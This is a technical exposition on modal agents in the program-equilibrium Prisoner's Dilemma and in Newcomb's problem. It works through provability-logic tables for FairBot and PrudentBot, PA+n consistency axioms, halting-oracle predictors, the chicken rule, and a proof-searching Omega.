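The agent that took the $5 bill instead of the $10 bill has almost the same definition. Suppose its search is unlimited and the only possible payoffs are $0, $5 and $10. Then the sentence "taking the 5 yields 5, and taking the 10 yields 0" is true exactly if the agent takes the 5. Let a mean that the agent takes the 5. Then a ↔ □a, which holds at every world.

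DefectBot defects at every world, which gives FairBot a different row:

| FairBot against DefectBot | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot (⊥) | D | D | D |
| FairBot (□⊥) | C | D | D |

FairBot cooperates at world 0 only because every boxed statement is true there. From world 1 onward its row has D, which is its actual action.

To predict PrudentBot against FairBot, the program first needs FairBot's row against DefectBot, which it has just calculated.

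| PrudentBot against FairBot | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot (□⊥) | C | D | D |
| ¬□⊥ → FairBot defects against DefectBot | true | true | true |
| PrudentBot | C | C | C |
| FairBot | C | C | C |

The second row is true at world 0 because ¬□⊥ is false there, and true at every later world because FairBot defects. PrudentBot's second box therefore holds everywhere, and the rest of its definition is the same as FairBot's. By the same reasoning, PrudentBot cooperates with itself.

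Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot's first box always holds, but the second does not:

| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot against DefectBot | C | C | C |
| ¬□⊥ → CooperateBot defects against DefectBot | true | false | false |
| PrudentBot (□□⊥) | C | C | D |

PrudentBot's row against CooperateBot changes at world 2, one world later than FairBot's row against DefectBot. PrudentBot's true action is D, so it exploits CooperateBot, whereas FairBot cooperates with it.

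An agent can also end up cooperating after the table shows it defecting at the first few worlds. Arbital's *Modal combat* matches FairBot with an agent that cooperates exactly when PA does not prove that its opponent cooperates. This agent defects at worlds 0 and 1 and cooperates from world 2 onward, while FairBot cooperates only at world 0. The agent's closed formula is ¬□□⊥, so it ends up cooperating with a FairBot that defects. The article derives an equivalent formula but mistakenly calls it false, although ¬□□⊥ is true if PA is sound. Its conclusion that FairBot defects is still correct.

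### When the values settle

The modal depth of a formula is the largest number of boxes nested inside one another. A closed formula of depth d has the same value at every world from d onward. If d = 0, the formula has no boxes, so its value is the same at every world. For larger d, suppose φ has depth d − 1 and its value is constant from world d − 1. At world d, □φ requires φ to hold at worlds 0 to d − 1. At a higher world, □φ also requires φ to hold at some additional worlds, but φ has the same value there as at world d − 1. So □φ is constant from world d, and combining formulas that are constant from world d with ∧, ¬ or → gives a formula that is also constant from world d.

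A predictor that hasn't worked out the closed formula can count boxes instead. A boxed formula is true at a world only if the formula inside the box holds at every lower world, so moving up the chain can change it from true to false but never back. The values of all the boxes at one world also determine their values at the next, so if no box changes between two neighbouring worlds, no box changes after that. If a match involves b different boxed formulas, including those in the side matches against simpler agents, both actions therefore stop changing by world b.

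The value a closed formula settles on is its true value. Suppose a closed formula φ of depth d holds from world d onward. Then ¬□ᵈ⊥ → φ holds at every world, because ¬□ᵈ⊥ is false below world d and φ is true from d onward. GL therefore proves this implication, and so does PA. PA+d is PA with the added axiom ¬□ᵈ⊥, so it proves φ. If PA is sound, so is PA+d, and φ is true. If φ settles on false, the same argument applies to ¬φ.

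### Consistency axioms instead of an oracle

PA+d therefore settles every match whose closed formulas have depth at most d. If PA is sound, PA+n proves a closed formula exactly when the formula holds at world n and every higher world. The world where the agent's row stops changing determines the weakest system that proves a prediction correct.

| Prediction | Closed formula for cooperation | Weakest system that proves it |
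|---|---|---|
| FairBot cooperates with FairBot | ⊤ | PA |
| PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot | ⊤ | PA |
| FairBot defects against DefectBot | □⊥ | PA+1 |
| PrudentBot defects against DefectBot | □⊥ | PA+1 |
| PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot | □□⊥ | PA+2 |

PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot because FairBot cooperates in world 0. PA+1 excludes world 0 and leaves only worlds where FairBot defects. PA+2 also excludes world 1, the last world where PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot.

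A halting oracle would give the same predictions, but in these matches each of its answers about an endless search is also a theorem of some PA+d. So a predictor without an oracle could list the proofs of PA+1, PA+2 and so on until it found one that settled the match, though the table is much quicker. The predictor must trust the axioms ¬□ᵈ⊥. No single d is enough for all modal agents, because for any world chosen in advance, some agent's row changes later.

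A table can be turned back into a formula. World n is the only world at which both ¬□ⁿ⊥ and □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ hold, so a combination of such formulas can describe any row that eventually stops changing. Every closed formula is equivalent to a combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on. This is the normal form theorem for closed formulas, which Boolos (2010), in *On GL*, counts among the oldest results in provability logic.

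### Why PrudentBot uses two systems

PrudentBot searches for one proof in PA and the other in PA+1, and this difference lets it cooperate with FairBot. To cooperate, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, which PA cannot do.

Suppose a variant of PrudentBot searches for both proofs in PA. Its second box against FairBot is then □¬□⊥, which holds at world 0 but fails from world 1 onward because ¬□⊥ is false at world 0. The variant and FairBot therefore defect against each other. The variant also defects against a copy of itself, because PA likewise cannot prove the true statement that the copy defects against DefectBot.

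The consistency assumption has to be inside the box. This problem came up in the discussion under the post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, for another design of PrudentBot based on Payor's condition. Assuming PA's consistency from outside was enough to show that a FairBot defects against DefectBot, but the new PrudentBot had to prove this within its own proof search, where the outside assumption wasn't available. In terms of the chain, an axiom that rules out world 0 as the real world doesn't remove it from the worlds that a box refers to.

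PrudentBot also needs to test its opponents against a third party, such as DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues show that no modal agent of rank 0 can achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and also defect against CooperateBot. If a rank 0 agent gets FairBot to cooperate, PA proves that the agent cooperates, and hence also that FairBot does. FairBot's row is then C at every world, just like CooperateBot's. The agent has no other information about its opponent, so it must treat the two alike.

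Some trustworthy opponents still fail PrudentBot's test. One, from the discussion of *Is there only one FairBot?*, cooperates exactly when PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates, or □□[Z(X) = C]. It cooperates with itself, and if PA is sound nobody can exploit it. Against DefectBot its formula becomes □□⊥, so its row is C at worlds 0 and 1 and D afterwards. PrudentBot defects against it because PA+1 cannot prove that it defects against DefectBot without proving PA+1's own consistency.

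If PrudentBot runs its second search in PA+2, it cooperates with this opponent. Barasz and colleagues note that any higher PA+n would also work, and that raising n lets PrudentBot cooperate with more agents without making it exploitable. But raising n also makes PrudentBot harder to predict. When the second search runs in PA+n, PrudentBot's formula against CooperateBot is □ⁿ⁺¹⊥, and a predictor needs PA+(n+1) to prove that PrudentBot defects.

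### Opponents that are too slow

A modal agent is itself a kind of predictor, since it acts on what it can prove about its opponent. Its formula refers to a fixed collection of proofs, which limits what it can predict. Barasz and colleagues demonstrate this with a family of agents called WaitFairBot. For each number K, WaitFairBot_K cooperates with Z exactly when

¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → [Z(WaitFairBot_K) = C]).

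The first condition is true in reality but false at worlds 0 to K, so WaitFairBot_K defects at all of those worlds whatever its opponent does. The second condition makes it a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+K.

Let X be any modal agent that defects against DefectBot. For all large enough K, X and WaitFairBot_K fail to cooperate with each other. Barasz and colleagues leave out the full proof but suggest using the worlds, and the argument for this part is short:

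1. X's row against DefectBot reads D from some world n onward. Choose K to be at least n.
2. Up to world K, WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone, exactly like DefectBot. X's action at a world depends only on lower worlds, so X defects against WaitFairBot_K at world K.
3. From world K + 1 onward, WaitFairBot_K's first condition holds, but its second requires X to have cooperated at world K. So WaitFairBot_K defects against X at every world.

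An agent can cope with a particular WaitFairBot by using stronger axioms. The table shows WaitFairBot_1 against the usual FairBot and against a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+2.

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C | D | D | D |
| WaitFairBot_1 against FairBot | D | D | D | D |
| PA+2 FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| WaitFairBot_1 against PA+2 FairBot | D | D | C | C |

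The PA+2 FairBot ignores its opponent's defections at worlds 0 and 1, where ¬□□⊥ is false. WaitFairBot_1 is cooperating by world 2, and both agents cooperate from then on. WaitFairBot_2 waits one world longer, so the PA+2 FairBot does not cooperate with it. A FairBot needs PA+(K+1) to cooperate with WaitFairBot_K, so no fixed choice of axioms is enough for every K.

An outside predictor avoids this limitation because it can extend the table as far as a particular match requires, while a modal agent has to play every opponent with the same formula.

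### How much computation the method needs

Calculating the table takes time polynomial in the length of the agents' formulas, provided that they are written out in full. A match with b boxed formulas needs at most b + 1 columns, and each column takes a small number of steps for each symbol in the formulas. Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that computes the outcome of a match between two modal agents, and used it to check the results in the paper. A later extension handles payoff-searching agents.

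Deciding whether GL proves a formula is harder when the formula has variables. According to *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic* (2013), the problem is PSPACE-complete even for formulas with only one variable, which makes it as hard as any problem a program can solve with polynomial memory. For closed formulas, which have no variables, a program can decide the question in polynomial time. A predictor faces this easier case because it knows both agents, so no variables remain in its question.

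Closed formulas are hard to decide in some related logics. Japaridze's logic GLP has an infinite series of boxes for increasingly strong kinds of provability, and deciding which of its closed formulas are provable is again PSPACE-complete. With any fixed finite number of these boxes, the problem takes polynomial time. *The closed fragment of IL is PSPACE hard* (2020) shows that deciding closed formulas is also PSPACE-hard in the basic interpretability logic IL, which extends GL with a way to compare the strength of theories.

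Designing an agent is harder than predicting one. The post *Modal SAT* asks whether, given two lists of modal agents, some modal agent can get every agent on the first list to cooperate with it while it defects against every agent on the second. This problem is NP-hard, though checking the outcome of each match for a proposed agent is easy.

### Where the method stops

CliqueBot cooperates only with opponents whose source code is identical to its own. An ordinary program can predict it by comparing the two source codes, but the table can't be used to predict it because CliqueBot isn't a modal agent. Modal agents treat two opponents alike if PA proves that those opponents always act alike, whereas CliqueBot cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against a copy with a trivial change in its code.

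The restriction to modal agents affects which agents can be exploited. JustBot cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. No modal agent can treat JustBot and FairBot differently, so none can exploit JustBot. But a program that compares source code can exploit JustBot by cooperating with FairBot's exact code and defecting against everything else.

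Modal agents can sometimes recognise themselves without reading source code. *Modal SAT self cooperation* uses two test opponents, which defect at first and begin to cooperate at worlds n and n + 1 respectively. An agent with fewer than n boxes always ends up treating both opponents the same way. The post constructs an agent with more boxes, which cooperates with one test opponent and defects against the other. This agent also cooperates with any agent that treats the two opponents as it does, so it cooperates with itself, without changing how it acts towards agents with fewer than n boxes.

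*Infinite Modal Combat* (Kramár, 2015) examines agents that can refer to infinitely many others. An infinite family of agents causes no difficulty if every member has the same formula and refers only to other members and to ordinary modal agents, because each member is then equivalent to a single finite agent. But Kramár also describes an agent, ProveCollatzBot_1, that cooperates with itself only if it can prove the Collatz conjecture. This conjecture says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1 eventually leads to 1 from any positive integer. Predicting ProveCollatzBot_1 requires knowing whether such a proof exists.

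Kramár's other example is TailBot, which would cooperate exactly with those opponents whose rows eventually contain only C. If TailBot were possible, EpimenidesBot, which does the opposite, would be too. But two copies of EpimenidesBot could never settle, because both should defect if their rows ended in C and cooperate if their rows ended in D. Kramár also sketches EvenBot, which cooperates only if its opponent first cooperates at an even-numbered world. No finite modal agent can do this against arbitrarily slow opponents, but Kramár says a program can still compute EvenBot's actions in polynomial time. There may therefore be a class of predictable agents larger than the class of modal agents, although Kramár had not finished defining EvenBot.

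Barasz and colleagues mention an agent whose action no PA+n can determine. Let PA+ω be the system that contains the axioms of every PA+n, and let the agent cooperate exactly when PA+ω is consistent. If PA is sound, PA+ω is consistent and the agent cooperates. If some PA+n proved that the agent cooperates, PA+ω would prove it too, and would therefore prove its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's second theorem. The program "Print C" predicts the agent correctly, but proving that prediction requires an axiom beyond those of every PA+n. The table cannot supply the prediction either, because the truth value of every closed formula of GL stops changing at some finite world, where some PA+n proves or refutes the formula. The table also fails when FairBot plays an arbitrary program, and no ordinary program can predict FairBot correctly against every such opponent.

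## What a halting oracle can predict, and where it fails

For any program M, let X_M be the agent that cooperates with everyone if M halts, and defects against everyone if M runs forever. FairBot cooperates with X_M exactly if M halts:

- If M halts, PA can verify its steps one by one. PA therefore proves that M halts, and hence that X_M cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot cooperates.
- If M never halts, it is false that X_M cooperates with FairBot. If PA is sound, it doesn't prove this false sentence, so FairBot defects.

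A program that predicted FairBot's move against every X_M would therefore decide whether any given program halts, which no ordinary program can do. For example, if M checks the even numbers from 4 upward and halts at the first one that is not the sum of two primes, then FairBot cooperates with X_M exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

A predictor with a halting oracle can predict FairBot, because FairBot's action depends only on whether PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and one oracle query can determine that. This works even when the predictor cannot predict the opponent. Suppose the opponent cooperates exactly if a given Turing machine M halts on every input, which is a Π2 condition. No program with a halting oracle can determine for every M whether this opponent cooperates, but a program with that oracle can still predict what FairBot does against it.

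The oracle saves time even when a proof exists. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) shows how to construct true sentences whose shortest proofs in a formal system are too long for any human to write down or read. A predictor that ran FairBot would have to wait for it to find such a proof, while the oracle answers in one step.

### When the agent's axioms are false

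The argument about X_M assumes that PA is sound. Suppose FairBot instead searches for proofs in PA plus the false axiom □⊥, and M is a program that searches for a contradiction in PA. M never halts, but the false axiom implies that it does. FairBot therefore cooperates with X_M, so its action no longer shows whether M halts.

Even so, predicting this FairBot against every opponent requires a halting oracle. This follows from the Friedman–Goldfarb–Harrington theorem. *Turing jumps through provability* (Joosten, 2015) proves the theorem for any system T that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. If T is consistent, then for every Σ1 sentence σ there is a sentence ρ that T proves if and only if σ is true. The diagonal lemma gives a ρ that means "some number makes σ true, and no smaller number codes a proof of ρ in T".

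- Suppose σ is true but T doesn't prove ρ. Then some number makes σ true, and no smaller number codes a proof of ρ, so ρ is true. But ρ is a Σ1 sentence, and T proves every true Σ1 sentence, so T proves ρ after all.
- Suppose T proves ρ but σ is false. The proof has some code number, and no number up to that one makes σ true. T can check this, and it follows that ρ is false. T then proves both ρ and its negation, so T is inconsistent.

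If the opponent cooperates exactly when ρ is true, a FairBot that uses T cooperates exactly when σ is true. A predictor of this FairBot could therefore settle every Σ1 sentence.

### Agents that ask several questions

Some agents base their action on several questions about provability, like the programs in *From halting oracles to modal logic*, which translate into modal formulas. A predictor with a halting oracle can follow such an agent's code and ask the oracle each question as it comes up. It therefore doesn't have to consider every combination of answers, of which there are 1,024 for ten yes-or-no questions, and it can also predict agents whose later questions depend on earlier answers.

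Predicting these agents is at least as hard as predicting FairBot. Consider a universe where pressing a button pays $10 if M halts and nothing if it doesn't, and not pressing it pays $5. If M halts, PA proves that pressing the button pays $10, and the payoff-searching agent presses it. If M never halts, PA's proofs cannot lead the agent to press for $10, because PA is sound, so the agent leaves the button alone and gets $5. For PrudentBot, consider an opponent that defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with everyone else if and only if M halts. PrudentBot cooperates with this opponent if and only if M halts.

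The table shows which oracle a single predictor needs to predict every agent of a given type in any universe. The predictor must also recognise when an agent will never act.

| Type of agent | What determines its action | Oracle needed |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for proofs up to a length limit | A finite computation | None |
| Searches until it finds a proof, and never acts if there is none | Whether an ordinary program halts | Halting oracle |
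| Asks finitely many questions about what PA proves | The answers to finitely many Σ1 questions | Halting oracle |
| Uses a halting oracle without limit | What a program with a halting oracle does, and whether it halts | Second-level oracle |
| Asks finitely many questions about what PA+Π1 proves | The answers to finitely many Σ2 questions | Second-level oracle |

An agent with no limit on its use of a halting oracle might keep querying it forever. A predictor with the same oracle can run the agent and will be right whenever the agent acts. If the agent never acts, the run never ends and the predictor produces no prediction.

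Searches in PA+Π1, whose axioms include every true Π1 sentence, also require a second-level oracle. A proof in PA+Π1 uses finitely many axioms, and a halting oracle can check whether each added axiom is true. A program with a halting oracle can therefore search for these proofs, and a second-level oracle can determine whether the search will succeed.

No weaker oracle in the hierarchy is enough. To see this, let the machine M in X_M consult a halting oracle. If M halts, it has received only finitely many answers from the oracle. PA can prove each answer that a program halts, and each answer that a program never halts is a true Π1 sentence and therefore an axiom of PA+Π1. So PA+Π1 proves that M halts whenever M halts, and a FairBot that uses PA+Π1 cooperates with X_M exactly when M halts. Joosten proves the corresponding result for every finite level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

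These requirements apply to predicting every agent of a type. A predictor with a weaker oracle can still predict particular agents correctly, and stronger axioms sometimes help it do so.

### Newcomb's problem with a halting oracle

The agent A in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* is one of those that ask finitely many questions. A knows its own code and the code of the universe U, in which Omega decides whether to fill the opaque box by running A. It uses a formal system S, such as PA, and chooses in three steps:

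1. For each action a, A asks whether S proves A() ≠ a. If S does, A takes that action at once.
2. For each action a, A looks for a payoff u such that S proves A() = a → U() = u. If it finds none for some action, it gives up.
3. A takes the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

Step 1 is called "playing chicken with the universe." Newcomb's problem has two actions and four conceivable payoffs ($0, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000), so A needs at most two questions for step 1 and eight for step 2.

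A halting oracle can help here even though A itself uses one and the oracle only answers questions about ordinary programs. A asks the oracle whether a search for a certain proof halts, not whether A itself halts, and that search is an ordinary program even when the sentence it tries to prove is about A. S does need some axioms about the oracle. In the discussion under the post, Slepnev suggested that it might be enough to have an axiom that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

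Two lemmas show that A takes one box.

**Lemma 1.** S proves A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and A() = 2 → U() = 1,000. Both follow from the code of U alone, because the two calls to A return the same value.

**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, it proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose S proved A() = 1 → U() = 42. Together with Lemma 1, this would give a proof of A() ≠ 1, since U cannot return two different payoffs. In step 1, A would find a proof that rules out one of its actions and take that action, so S would have proved something false. The same argument works for A() = 2.

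So A finds nothing in step 1, and in step 2 it finds $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. It takes one box.

Omega predicts this by running A and passing A's queries to the halting oracle. Although U runs A, this doesn't cause an infinite regress, because A never runs U. A only queries what S can prove about U's code, and it finishes after at most ten queries.

The same agent works in other universes where S can prove the payoff of each action. A does not need to be told which parts of the universe are copies of itself. If someone rewrites U to be hard to read, A still takes one box, as long as S proves the new program equivalent to the old one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, S proves that both players act alike, so A compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates.

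### What the chicken rule does

Without step 1, A might act on a spurious proof. Vladimir Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012) gives an example in which a contrived proof system first lists the sentences "if the agent one-boxes, it gets 0" and "if the agent two-boxes, it gets 1,000". An agent that believes these sentences takes both boxes, which makes both sentences true, as with the agent that took the $5 bill. The proof system contains no error, but the agent makes the worse choice by relying on it.

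The chicken rule prevents this by ensuring that S cannot prove which action A takes. S can still prove what would follow from each action, as in Lemma 1, and A needs only these conditional statements to choose. Nesov suggests that controlling an event may mean being unable to predict it outright but able to predict it given one's own action.

The rule works only if S is sound; consistency isn't enough. An argument in the discussion under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* shows what can go wrong. Let S be PA plus the false axiom □⊥, and suppose A checks one-boxing first.

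1. S proves that S itself is inconsistent, and therefore that S proves everything, including A() ≠ 1.
2. From the code of A, S concludes that the chicken rule makes A take one box. So S proves A() = 1, and hence A() ≠ 2.
3. If PA is consistent, so is S, and S doesn't prove A() ≠ 1. The oracle correctly answers no to A's question about one-boxing and yes to its question about two-boxing.
4. The chicken rule makes A take both boxes, and it gets $1,000.

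If A checked two-boxing first, it would take one box instead. With this S, A always takes the action it checks second, regardless of the payoffs.

An agent can also use the rule without an oracle. Suppose the two proofs in Lemma 1 have at most L symbols each. In Nesov's version, the agent first checks all proofs up to a limit slightly above 2L, and if one of them rules out an action, it takes that action. Otherwise, it looks for payoffs in proofs of at most L symbols. If there were a spurious proof of that length, combining it with the correct proof from Lemma 1 would give a proof that rules out one of the agent's actions. This proof would be within the first limit and would trigger the rule. If S is sound, this never happens, so the agent finds only the correct payoffs.

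A predictor can model this agent without an oracle, as it can other agents with a length limit, but the agent's designer has to know L. A commenter on Nesov's post pointed out that raising the limit changes the agent's code, which might make proofs about the agent longer. Nesov replied that L must still be large enough after the limit is raised.

### Does the agent need the rule?

The payoff-searching agent has no separate chicken rule, yet it also takes one box. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) explains why the order of its search protects it. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs in order, uses a halting oracle to check whether PA proves that the action yields each payoff, and stores the first one that PA proves. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff. The payoff in the agent's universe must depend only on the action, and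 PA must be able to prove the true payoff of each action.

For each action, the agent stores either the true payoff or the first payoff on the list. If it stores a false payoff, PA must have proved two different payoffs for that action, and therefore that the agent won't take it. PA then proves, for every payoff on the list, that the action yields that payoff, so the agent stores the first one.

The agent's choice therefore depends only on the first payoff on each list and the true payoffs. Leaving ties aside, say that action a dominates action b if the true payoff of a and the first payoff on a's list are both higher than the first payoff on b's list. The agent takes the one action that

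- dominates every action with a higher true payoff, and
- is not dominated by any action with a lower true payoff.

For example, suppose the agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If the list for the $5 bill starts with $5 and the list for the $10 bill starts with $0, taking the $5 dominates taking the $10, and the agent takes the $5. If both lists start with $10, neither action dominates, and the agent takes the $10.

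An ordinary program can apply this test in one pass through the actions, even though the agent uses a halting oracle. This is consistent with the table because the program is given the true payoffs. In the universe with the button, finding the payoffs requires determining whether M halts.

Benson-Tilsen also proves that the only search orders that guarantee the best action in every universe of this type are those in which each list starts with the highest possible payoff, or with a symbol that counts as higher than any payoff. Checking whether PA proves that an action yields an impossibly high payoff amounts to checking whether PA proves that the agent won't take that action, which is what the chicken rule checks. The payoff-searching agent starts with the highest payoff, so it has the same protection.

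Benson-Tilsen is not entirely satisfied with the chicken rule, because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The result about search orders is some evidence that agents of this kind need the rule, though Benson-Tilsen calls the evidence small.

### Two players who run each other

In Newcomb's problem, Omega can run the agent because the agent doesn't run Omega. This doesn't work when two players each try to predict the other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the problem with Matching Pennies, in which two players who know each other's source code each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ.

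No oracle can give both players correct predictions of each other if each then chooses the winning reply. If the first player chooses heads, the second predicts this and chooses tails. But then the first player should have predicted tails and chosen tails as well. Every pair of definite choices fails because one of the players has lost and could have won by choosing differently.

If the players are programs that run each other, neither finishes, so neither makes a choice. The same happens when two players simulate each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

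The economist Ken Binmore discussed this problem in the 1980s, in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote. He imagined players exchanging their code numbers before the game. A universal Turing machine, which can run any program, can then work out what its opponents will do, but according to Binmore it cannot do this perfectly "and simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

A player with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary program and choose the winning reply. But if both players have the oracle, they can again run each other forever.

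### Why the same oracle cannot detect the loop

A player might try to avoid the loop by first checking whether running the opponent will ever end. In simple cases it can do this, for instance by checking whether the opponent's code is identical to its own. But a test that worked for every opponent with a halting oracle would solve the halting problem for programs that use a halting oracle, and no program with only a halting oracle can solve that problem. The proof uses the contrary step again. Suppose a program H, using a halting oracle, were such a test. Then a program T could run H on T's own code, loop forever if H outputs that T halts, and halt if H outputs that T never halts. T needs no oracle beyond the halting oracle H uses, so H should be right about T, but it is wrong.

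An outside predictor with a second-level oracle can tell that two players with halting oracles will run each other forever. If the players also get a second-level oracle, they can again run each other forever, and the predictor needs a third-level oracle to detect the loop.

The proof doesn't depend on which oracle H and T share, so it applies at every level. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, no type of machine in the hierarchy has the answers about its own type.

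Players with the same oracle can still predict each other correctly in some cases. Two FairBots with a halting oracle can cooperate because neither runs the other. Each checks only whether there is a proof that the other cooperates, which the oracle can always determine. But a FairBot defects against an opponent whose cooperation is true but not provable, so checking for proofs does not predict every action correctly.

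### An oracle for all arithmetical truth

Each oracle in the hierarchy settles sentences only up to some number of alternating quantifiers. Imagine an oracle that settles every sentence of arithmetic. A predictor with this truth oracle would be right about every agent that a formula of arithmetic can describe, against every opponent of the same kind. These agents include

- FairBots that search in PA plus the true sentences of any fixed finite level;
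- programs that use a halting oracle, a second-level oracle or any higher oracle of finite level;
- the agent that cooperates exactly if PA+ω is consistent, whose action no PA+n can determine.

None of these agents can do the opposite of every prediction. To do so, an agent would have to refer to the truth of arithmetical sentences in general, which Alfred Tarski proved no formula of arithmetic can define.

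The predictor fails again if the agents can also consult the truth oracle. An agent can then run the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts, or two agents can run each other forever. The proof about H and T also applies to programs with a truth oracle, so deciding whether these programs halt requires a stronger oracle.

Replacing provability with truth would also make FairBot's definition fail. Let P and Q be the sentences that the first and second agents cooperate. If each agent cooperates exactly when the other does, the definitions give only P ↔ Q, which doesn't determine what the agents do. If the second agent instead cooperates exactly when the first defects, they give P ↔ Q and Q ↔ ¬P, which no pair of actions satisfies.

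With provability, the second pair of definitions becomes P ↔ □Q and Q ↔ □¬P, and the chain of worlds gives the solution:

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent (□Q) | C | C | D |
| Second agent (□¬P) | C | D | D |

Both agents therefore defect. The second agent defects although the first does too, because PA cannot prove that the first agent defects.

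## Newcomb's problem when the predictor itself searches for proofs

When Omega predicts the payoff-searching agent by running it, the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Suppose Omega searches for a proof instead, and fills the opaque box exactly when PA proves that the agent will take one box. An agent that always takes one box finds the box full, because there is a very short proof from its code that it will do so, but the payoff-searching agent finds the box empty.

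Fallenstein and Nate Soares discovered this by extending Barasz and Herreshoff's program for matches between modal agents to handle payoff-searching agents, then running it on this version of Newcomb's problem. The program showed the agent taking its default action, which it does only when all its searches fail. Fallenstein and Soares thought they had already proved a different result on a whiteboard. They rechecked that proof, found a mistake, and then proved the program's result by hand.

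### The choice at each world

Let a be the sentence "the agent takes one box". Omega fills the opaque box exactly when □a is true, so one-boxing yields $1,000,000 if □a is true and $0 if not. Two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and $1,000 in the same two cases.

The agent tries the payoffs in the order $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000, $0. For each one, suppose it first looks for a proof that one-boxing yields that payoff, then for a proof that two-boxing does. A formula with the modal operator □ in front holds at a world when the formula is true at all lower worlds on the chain, so at each world the agent acts on the first implication in its list that is true at every lower world.

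| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box | full | full | empty | empty | empty |
| Action | one box | two boxes | two boxes | one box | default |
| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 or $1,000 |

- **World 0.** There are no lower worlds, so no implication has a counterexample. The agent acts on the first in its list, "one-boxing yields $1,001,000", and takes one box.
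- **World 1.** That implication now has a counterexample, because one-boxing yielded $1,000,000 at world 0. The agent hasn't two-boxed at any lower world, so nothing contradicts "two-boxing yields $1,001,000", and it takes both boxes.
- **World 2.** The same implication still has no counterexample, so the agent two-boxes again. But it also two-boxed at world 1, so □a is now false and the box is empty.
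- **World 3.** Two-boxing yielded only $1,000 at world 2. The agent has one-boxed only at world 0, where it got $1,000,000, so it takes one box. The box is empty.
- **World 4.** Each action has now had two different payoffs at lower worlds. All eight implications have counterexamples, and the agent takes its default action.

A counterexample at one world also counts at every higher world, so nothing changes after world 4. So the agent takes its default action, and the box is empty. The agent gets $1,000 if its default is two-boxing and nothing if its default is one-boxing, even though Omega was meant to reward one-boxing.

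The result is different if the agent tries two-boxing first for each payoff:

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box | full | empty | empty | empty |
| Action | two boxes | two boxes | one box | one box |
| Payoff | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

This agent never reaches its default, because from world 3 onward it acts on "one-boxing yields $0", the only implication without a counterexample. It therefore takes one box and gets $0. Two-boxing would be better, but PA cannot prove what two-boxing yields, because the box is full at world 0 and empty at world 1. So Fallenstein and Soares's answer holds only when the agent tries one-boxing first.

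When Omega runs the agent, the search order does not affect the final choice. The agent two-boxes at one of the first two worlds, then one-boxes at every world from world 2 onward and receives $1,000,000.

### Why the box stays empty

A proof-searching Omega never fills the box for this agent, whichever action the agent tries first. To see why, suppose PA proved that the agent takes one box.

1. PA would then prove "two-boxing yields $1,001,000", because it would have ruled out two-boxing.
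2. PA would not prove "one-boxing yields $1,001,000". No one-boxer can get that sum, so such a proof would also show that the agent doesn't take one box, and PA would be inconsistent.
3. The agent would therefore find the proof about two-boxing at the highest payoff, and take both boxes.
4. PA would have proved something false.

If PA is sound, it therefore doesn't prove that the agent takes one box. The search for the highest payoff works like the chicken rule, which does no harm when Omega runs the agent, since Omega then doesn't need a proof. Here Omega does need one, so the search costs the agent $1,000,000.

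Removing $1,001,000 from the agent's list of payoffs fixes the problem if the agent tries one-boxing first. At world 0, it then acts on "one-boxing yields $1,000,000", which is true there because the box is full. No counterexample ever appears, so the agent one-boxes at every world. PA proves this, and the agent gets $1,000,000. But if it tries two-boxing first, it still ends up one-boxing and getting $0.

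Giving Omega stronger axioms doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent tries one-boxing first and its default is also one-boxing. When Omega uses PA, the agent takes one box at every world from 3 onward, so PA+3 proves that it takes one box, though PA doesn't. But if Omega uses PA+3 instead, the universe changes, and so does the agent's behavior. The box is now full at worlds 0 to 3, and the agent takes both boxes at worlds 1 to 4. It takes one box from world 5 onward, which PA+5 proves but PA+3 doesn't, so Omega still leaves the box empty. The same happens with any PA+n, in either search order.

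### When only the action matters

One problem is that this Omega can treat two agents differently even if they make the same choice. Compare an agent that always takes one box with an agent that takes one box exactly if PA is consistent. PA is consistent, so both take one box. PA proves that the first agent takes one box, so that agent gets $1,000,000. PA does not prove this about the second agent, which gets $0.

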